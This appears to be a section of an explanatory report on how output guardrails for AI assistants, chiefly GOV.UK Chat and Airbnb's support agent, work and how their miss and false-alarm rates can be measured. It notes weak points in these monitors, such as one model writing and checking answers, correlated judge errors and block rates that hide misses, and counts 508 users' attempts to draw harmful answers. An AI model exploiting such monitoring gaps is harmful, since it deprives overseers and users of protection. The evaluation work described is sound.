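*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes how the check works now:

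1. The language model writes an answer.
2. A second call to a model checks the answer against a numbered set of rules.
3. The second call returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" with the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4".
4. Software converts the numbers into names, so that developers can see which rules the answer broke.

The filter's rules cover topics such as personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The full set is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot check whether any rule mentions stereotypes. Even if one does, the filter could not detect that the assistant gives men and women different advice, because it examines one answer at a time.

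Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system from October 2025, lists a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for sorting questions, writing answers and checking them. Using the same model to write and check answers may weaken the check, because the model may miss the same problems in both steps. Yang found that even separate judges often missed the same dangerous actions. Nobody appears to have measured how much the errors in writing and checking overlap in GOV.UK Chat.

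Users see an answer only after it has passed the guardrails, and they wait 10.7 seconds for it on average. The developers are considering streaming, which test users liked, but they would have to redesign some of the guardrails and expect that to take substantial work.

### What the government's pilots measured

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports results from two pilots. In a web pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and in a later pilot in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670. Across both pilots, users made 508 attempts to get an inappropriate or harmful answer, which is about 2% of all questions if each attempt was one question. The report says the safeguards stopped every attempt. A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the same claim about the app pilot, which took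 place in October 2025.

If the 508 attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the true miss rate for such attempts would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. (At a miss rate of 0.6%, the chance of 508 successes in a row is 0.994 multiplied by itself 508 times, or just under 5%.)

However, the Government Digital Service does not explain how it found the attempts. If it counted only messages that its own checks had flagged, a perfect score would be almost inevitable, because any attempt the checks missed would not be among the 508. The figure would be much stronger evidence if staff had read all the conversations and identified the attempts themselves.

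The result also covers the whole system. The output filter, the model's training or a check on the user's question could have stopped each attempt, so the output filter may have stopped all 508 or none. The two pilots probably also used different filters, since the 2024 plan was to check answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the service used Claude by October 2025.

Staff also scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot. This is a sound way to measure accuracy, which was 90% in the latest figures, but the sample is small for finding rare toxic or biased replies. If one answer in 1,000 were unacceptable, a random sample of 1,084 would contain none about a third of the time.

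There is no published false-alarm rate either. The service now answers 88% of in-scope questions. The output filter may have blocked good answers to some of the remaining 12%, but other questions were too unclear or are not covered by the guidance. If the service counts a blocked answer as unanswered, the filter wrongly blocks answers to at most 12% of in-scope questions, and probably far fewer. According to the official record, the team measured precision and recall for the parts of the system that classify text, but the record gives no values.

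The assistant was quietly released to everyone who uses the app on 26 March 2026. By the official launch in mid-May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the pilot but does not list blocks or misses. The developers can find some of them because software monitors live conversations and flags possible safety problems for people to review, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which also says that no application of this kind is "completely foolproof".

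### Airbnb's trial runs

Airbnb has described its methods but not its error rates. QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026) summarises a conference talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng. Trained classifiers check customers' messages and the assistant's drafts for harmful content. The system also removes blocked messages from the conversation's history so that they cannot influence later replies. If a new problem appears, staff can respond at once with a list of text patterns, then with new instructions for a filter model, and later with a newly trained classifier.

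Before Airbnb lets a filter block anything, it tests the filter on real traffic with blocking turned off, which is called a shadow run. One run showed that a planned configuration would have blocked legitimate user messages. The summary does not give the number, but the episode is good evidence that a filter can look ready in development and still be too strict for real customers.

Airbnb uses a language model to label its real traffic, which is far cheaper than paying people. But the model's labelling errors distort a filter's measured miss rate, most when unacceptable replies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are unacceptable, and the model labels all of them correctly but mislabels 1% of the acceptable ones, a filter that made no errors would appear to miss 91% of the unacceptable replies.

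### From a block rate to a miss rate

The block rate, the share of replies that the filter stopped, is the easiest figure for an operator to take from its logs, but it does not show how many errors the filter made. According to *Persona Guardrail* (2026), block rates and disagreements between a trial filter and the active one help staff find cases to investigate in its monitoring system, but measuring error rates requires examples with known labels. The paper also warns against treating the active filter's verdicts as the truth.

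The two invented assistants below each send 100,000 replies and have the same block rate.

| Assistant | Unacceptable replies | Caught | Missed | Acceptable, blocked | Block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,200 | 2% | 20% |
| B | 5,000 | 1,900 | 3,100 | 100 | 2% | 62% |

To tell assistants A and B apart, each operator needs people to label a random sample of the replies that passed the filter. In a sample of 1,000, assistant A's operator would expect to find about two misses and assistant B's about 32. That difference is easy to see, but two misses are too few to estimate assistant A's miss rate precisely. Even if its operator knew that the filter had caught exactly 800 unacceptable replies, two misses in the sample would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 47%.

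A larger sample would narrow that range. The operator could also label more of the replies that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. It would still need to label some replies with very low scores, because these probably include polite stereotypes and other misses.

Appeals are an easier way to learn about false alarms. If customers can object to a blocked answer, staff can review the objections and count how many were justified. Neither Airbnb's summary nor the Government Digital Service's pilot results include an appeal rate. Appeals would reveal little about misses, because a customer who receives a subtly biased answer is unlikely to notice the bias.
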